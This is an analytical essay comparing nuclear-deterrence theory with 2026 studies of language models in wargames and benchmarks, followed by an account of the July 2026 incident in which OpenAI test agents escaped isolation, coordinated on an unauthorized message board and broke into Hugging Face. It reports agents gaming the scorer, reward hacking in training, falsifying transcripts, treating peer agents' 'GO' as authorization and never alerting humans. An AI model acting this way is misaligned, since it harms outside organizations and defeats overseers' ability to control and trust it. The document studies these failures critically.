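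This is a very clear example of the failure Sagan describes, in which a leader sets a limit and the system then breaks it. Under the rules, however, caution also protects against accidents. A side that only hinted at nuclear use could not launch a weapon by accident, because even an accidental move three steps up the ladder would leave it at a threat. Only a side that had already chosen several tactical strikes or something more extreme could reach all-out war by accident. Waltz could reply that a leader who feared nuclear war would have stopped much lower on the ladder.

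The game leaves out much of what both men thought mattered. Waltz expected leaders to wait and check what had happened, but the models had to move every turn and could not investigate. Sagan traced accidents to routines, rivalries and complex equipment, but the game generated them at random. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to accidents, not whether a system of agents would produce them.

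### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues released a much broader test in August 2026. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about how far to escalate in a crisis and the rest about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Changing the country in charge and adding sentences about the danger produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

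In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM.

The models often disagreed with themselves when they received the same prompt again, with only the order of the options changed:

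| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An erratic model is a problem for Waltz's argument even if its average answer is cautious. About 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. But consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation most often, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

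On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. The gap could reflect real differences in policy. In a small sample that the scholars read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

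Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model recommended the strongest action against another state's nuclear programme in less than 10 percent of its answers.

The models also advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 percent of answers, whichever country was asking. Waltz thought a bomb would make some countries safer, so the near-unanimous advice suggests that the models were following a widely accepted norm more than weighing each country's security.

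### Restraint without retaliation

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models each advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game. A launch guaranteed victory, and deterrence could play no part because the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent varied only how much the state needed the launch, and ran each case 30 times.

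GPT-5.2 launched in every run with an English prompt, even when it was certain to win without launching. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when it would otherwise lose, but never when the sides were level or it was ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97 percent of runs when losing, 93 percent when level and 40 percent when ahead. Both Claude models launched less often when they had less to gain. But the prompt gave no downside to launching, so they must have held back for some other reason. Sonnet's reasoning sometimes mentioned civilian deaths or morality, which the prompt did not.

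This restraint depended heavily on language. With the prompt in Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate when ahead fell from 40 percent to zero. In a separate test, Touchent used the English prompt and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the original 40 percent rate, although it did not change the options or their consequences.

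Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. A short instruction to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

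A company could easily add such an instruction to its agents' prompts. But Touchent's results suggest that another harmless-looking instruction could undo the benefit, so the company would need to retest its agents whenever it changed a prompt.

GPT-5.2's behavior depended heavily on the test. It launched every time in Touchent's English version, reached the level of nuclear use in 64 percent of its games in Payne's tournament, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers in the benchmark. These rates are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions. They are consistent with a model that launches when nothing can retaliate and hesitates when the consequences are serious. But the tests also differ in their stories, rules and available options, so we cannot attribute the different rates to the consequences alone. The differences between the tests also make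 it hard to tell whether newer models are more restrained than those of 2024.

### Four explanations for escalation

Nuclear threats may have failed in Payne's games because the models gave too little weight to the harm they faced. If so, deterrence really did fail, and Waltz's assumption does not hold for these models. Making war more destructive would then do little to change their behaviour.

The models may instead have been practising brinkmanship. Brinkmanship still takes losses into account, so a model practising it should give way once its opponent proves willing to accept more risk. The models never conceded, even though one side was often clearly losing, which counts against this explanation. But the rules may have made concessions pointless, because a side that surrendered lost the game just as surely as one that fought on.

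A third possibility is role-play. The models were trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War and may have written what a leader in a Cold War story would do. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic. Some scenarios included a warning that backing down would look weak, and one included a statement that survival required "decisive nuclear action". Payne replies that the models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each model's style persisted whichever state it played. This shows that the instructions did not determine the result, but each model may have played the part in its own way. Role-play as a president cannot explain the wars in Chupilkin's game, which had no countries or leaders.

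The scoring may also have rewarded escalation. A model that chose a milder action than its opponent generally lost territory, and territory decided the winner. Nuclear war destroyed military forces, but the score did not count dead civilians or ruined cities. However, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under the same scoring without using nuclear weapons, so the scoring cannot fully explain why models escalated.

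Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the game at a time. Suppose a successful attack earns 10 points and the chance of retaliation is 20 percent, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Attacking is worthwhile if retaliation loses the attacker 5 points, an expected loss of 1, but not if it loses the attacker 100, an expected loss of 20. A model that attacked equally often when only that number in the prompt changed would not be responding to the penalty, at least as the game presented it.

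Two more comparisons would help. One would replace the presidents with the managers of two rival firms, keeping the same choices and scores. The other would tell each side how much risk its opponent was willing to accept. The likely results, which are a reconstruction and not Payne's own predictions, are:

| Explanation | Raise the cost of war | Replace presidents with managers | Reveal how much risk each side accepts |
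|---|---|---|---|
| Models neglect costs | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Brinkmanship | Less escalation | Little change | Less determined side gives way |
| Role-play | Little change | Large change | Depends on the story |
| Scoring rewards escalation | Less escalation | Little change | Little change |

More than one explanation could be right, and the right explanation could differ between models. Touchent's results suggest such a difference, since Claude Opus responded to the size of the gain and GPT-5.2 did not.

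### Few games and no real losses

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with confidence. He also expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested, which included a version of Claude from May 2025. His games had only two players. Chupilkin found more war with three, so two-player games may understate the danger among larger groups of agents.

The benchmark has far more data but uses single multiple-choice questions, so a model cannot ask for more information, negotiate or see how its opponent reacts. Jensen and colleagues also did not collect answers from human experts. A 20 percent rate of nuclear threats may be alarming, but we do not know how often experienced officials would make such threats in the same scenarios.

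Losing a war had no consequences for a model outside the game. A company's agent may behave differently if it is responsible for real ships and customers, especially if its developers have trained it to protect them. Or it may behave the same, since a model gets its information about losses, real or invented, mainly from its operators. Experiments with invented countries cannot settle this, so researchers would have to test agents where companies use them, with the same tools, instructions and scores.

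## Incidents with AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the wargames, the attack did real harm to an outside organization. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

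### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to obtain a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model powered about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, powered the rest.

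Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. Before July, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

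times as likely to come up there as any other task.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a shared service that supplied the agents with software. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Many had stopped running the day before, for reasons METR could not establish.

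OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were probably no more than about 6 percent of them. But of 533 agents that were already on the board some hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part in it.

### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In August, OpenAI also described the search for solutions as a main cause. METR puts more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work. It used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave while joining the attack at its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main reason for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.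 METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it thinks the two motives often overlapped.

The agents had little need for answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their instructions said they would fail unless they used the intended flaw, and they expected the scorer to check this, based on the published paper on ExploitGym. So they looked for ways to make it seem that they had obtained a flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

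This was goal displacement from OpenAI's point of view. The company wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular flaws, but the agents pursued a passing mark. The displacement began before the test, during training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Such cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had rewarded behaviour it did not want, as an armed force does when it promotes officers for meeting the wrong target.

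The agents also pursued their own goal with considerable skill. METR thinks they reached some technical milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Their judgement was worse, and they spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. Some attacked Hugging Face because they thought its servers might run part of the test, though METR could not find out why they thought so. Others joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful. The attack was therefore a case of goal displacement in which the agents pursued the new goal competently but were limited by false beliefs they never corrected.

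Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and made helping the group a goal in itself, although OpenAI had not asked them to work together. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

### An organization that nobody designed

The agents soon divided the work. One agent with a large budget of computing time issued about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that could be traced back to that agent.

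They also invented rules for shared resources, such as naming an owner and letting others call for a hold or a veto. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file, and the owner thanked the agent after returning. In a riskier case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Such a short wait does little to slow the group down, because the other agents may not have time to object.

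The group learned from some of its mistakes. When one agent tried a dangerous experiment on its own machine and stopped sending messages, others warned everyone not to repeat it within about ten minutes. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

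Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then accepted the message as authorization. Some refused to take part, and OpenAI says a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Agents vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because they considered it manipulative. But no agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

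This supports Sagan's view that a group can do what many of its members think is wrong. It is less clear whether the group caused the behaviour, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. They may have joined because they had the same training, because they saw others joining, or both.

The incident also weakens an advantage that agent systems seemed to have over armed forces, since a company can keep a complete record of what its agents do. METR found that agents had falsified actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Even so, investigators can no longer assume that an agent's transcript is accurate.

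### Attackers with little to lose

The intrusion did not test nuclear-style deterrence between AI systems, because Hugging Face is a human organization and had not threatened the agents with retaliation. The main loss the agents faced was failing their own tasks.

The agents did weigh that loss. One had prepared an experiment that would send the others information about the scorer when the agent submitted its work. It removed the experiment because it estimated that the chance of ruining its submission was over 10 percent and the chance of learning anything useful was under 5 percent. Agents that expected to fail anyway took greater risks. Some had already seen the flag by improper means and thought the scorer would disqualify them. One of them still had a large budget left but agreed to end its run for the group's benefit, reasoning that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero".

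Waltz's theory can account for both decisions. In the threshold formula, the probability of retaliation needed for deterrence rises to 100 percent when the loss is zero. An impossible task can therefore turn an agent into an attacker that weighs consequences but has nothing left to lose. This application of the formula is a reconstruction, but it suggests that giving agents an acceptable way to stop could work better than threatening them.

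Retaliation would also have been difficult. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, nine days after the break-in. The agents had worked through a computer that an unrelated customer was renting from a cloud company. If Hugging Face had used agents that retaliated automatically, those agents might have attacked that customer.

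Hugging Face instead published what it knew on 16 July and went to the police. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced its involvement five days later, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. People had time to investigate and talk before anyone retaliated, which might not have been the case between two automated systems.

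### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents' behaviour is only half of the case for Sagan. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own reports give the sequence:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and going online without permission | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board |
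| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected |
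| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and found the link the next day |

On 27 June, investigators found that agents were using the software service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders responding to the outage did not understand this. They treated the problem as a security breach, which it was, and repaired the weaknesses they could identify. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect, but the agents created another once testing resumed.

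This pattern resembles the organizational failures Sagan described. People looked for the kind of problem their jobs had prepared them to find, and knowledge in one part of the company did not reach another. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident in arguing that AI companies are prone to the normalization of deviance. The on-call decision in June fits that argument, though it may also have been an ordinary misjudgement of something new.

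OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

METR's investigation cannot establish how well OpenAI responded, because the agreed scope excluded the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it marks every important omission in the text. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

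The investigation also risked correlated failure, because METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It used them because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. One of these agents failed to make clear that an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that the agents it used had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

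### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the incidents went back to April. People had misconfigured these tests, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. Anthropic's public disclosure also came much later, about three months after the earliest incident.

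Incidents with Meta's and Google's models involved an outside tester. A second organization may catch what the developer has missed, but each may also assume that the other has checked whether the test is properly isolated. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security testing firm, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Those incidents therefore should not count as further reports of that attack.

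The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included uneventful runs in its count, which the company disclosures do not. Of its 122 runs, 10 contained unsanctioned actions, or about 8 percent. Because the sample is small, the true rate in such tests could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. This rate is not an estimate of how often agents in ordinary businesses misbehave, and an unsanctioned action may be much less serious than a break-in.

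Disclosed incidents are not a representative sample of all incidents. A company has to notice an incident and decide to publish it, unless a victim does so first, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. Companies that look harder for failures may therefore appear less safe than those that do not look. Most of these cases also come from cybersecurity tests, in which testers ask agents to break into systems, often with fewer safeguards in place.

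### Whether the companies learned

The American military left its procedures largely unchanged after the false alarm of October 1962, but OpenAI made much larger changes. It shut down the research model, paused some training of models intended for release, and required monitoring of the models' reasoning in tests and training runs that use tools. In June, the run had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. In the most serious cases, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

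OpenAI is also changing what it rewards in training so that models learn to recognize broken tasks, ask for help or stop, and distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. This addresses the goal displacement more directly than a stronger barrier would.

OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in a training run again got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the run and paused other tool-using work with its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a safety concern can override commercial pressure, at least while the July attack is fresh in people's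 minds.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident. A company that searches its old records more carefully will find more incidents, so a late disclosure does not necessarily mean a new failure.

These changes may still be too weak for systems with very large numbers of agents. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. Suppose that this cut the chance that any one agent starts an attack from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. With 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack would still be

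1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86.

One agent may be enough if others follow it, so OpenAI also has to stop an attack from spreading.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work. METR's August investigation covered neither question, so OpenAI's account of what it has learned still depends mainly on its own tests. OpenAI has also had only a few months to show that the new rules will last.
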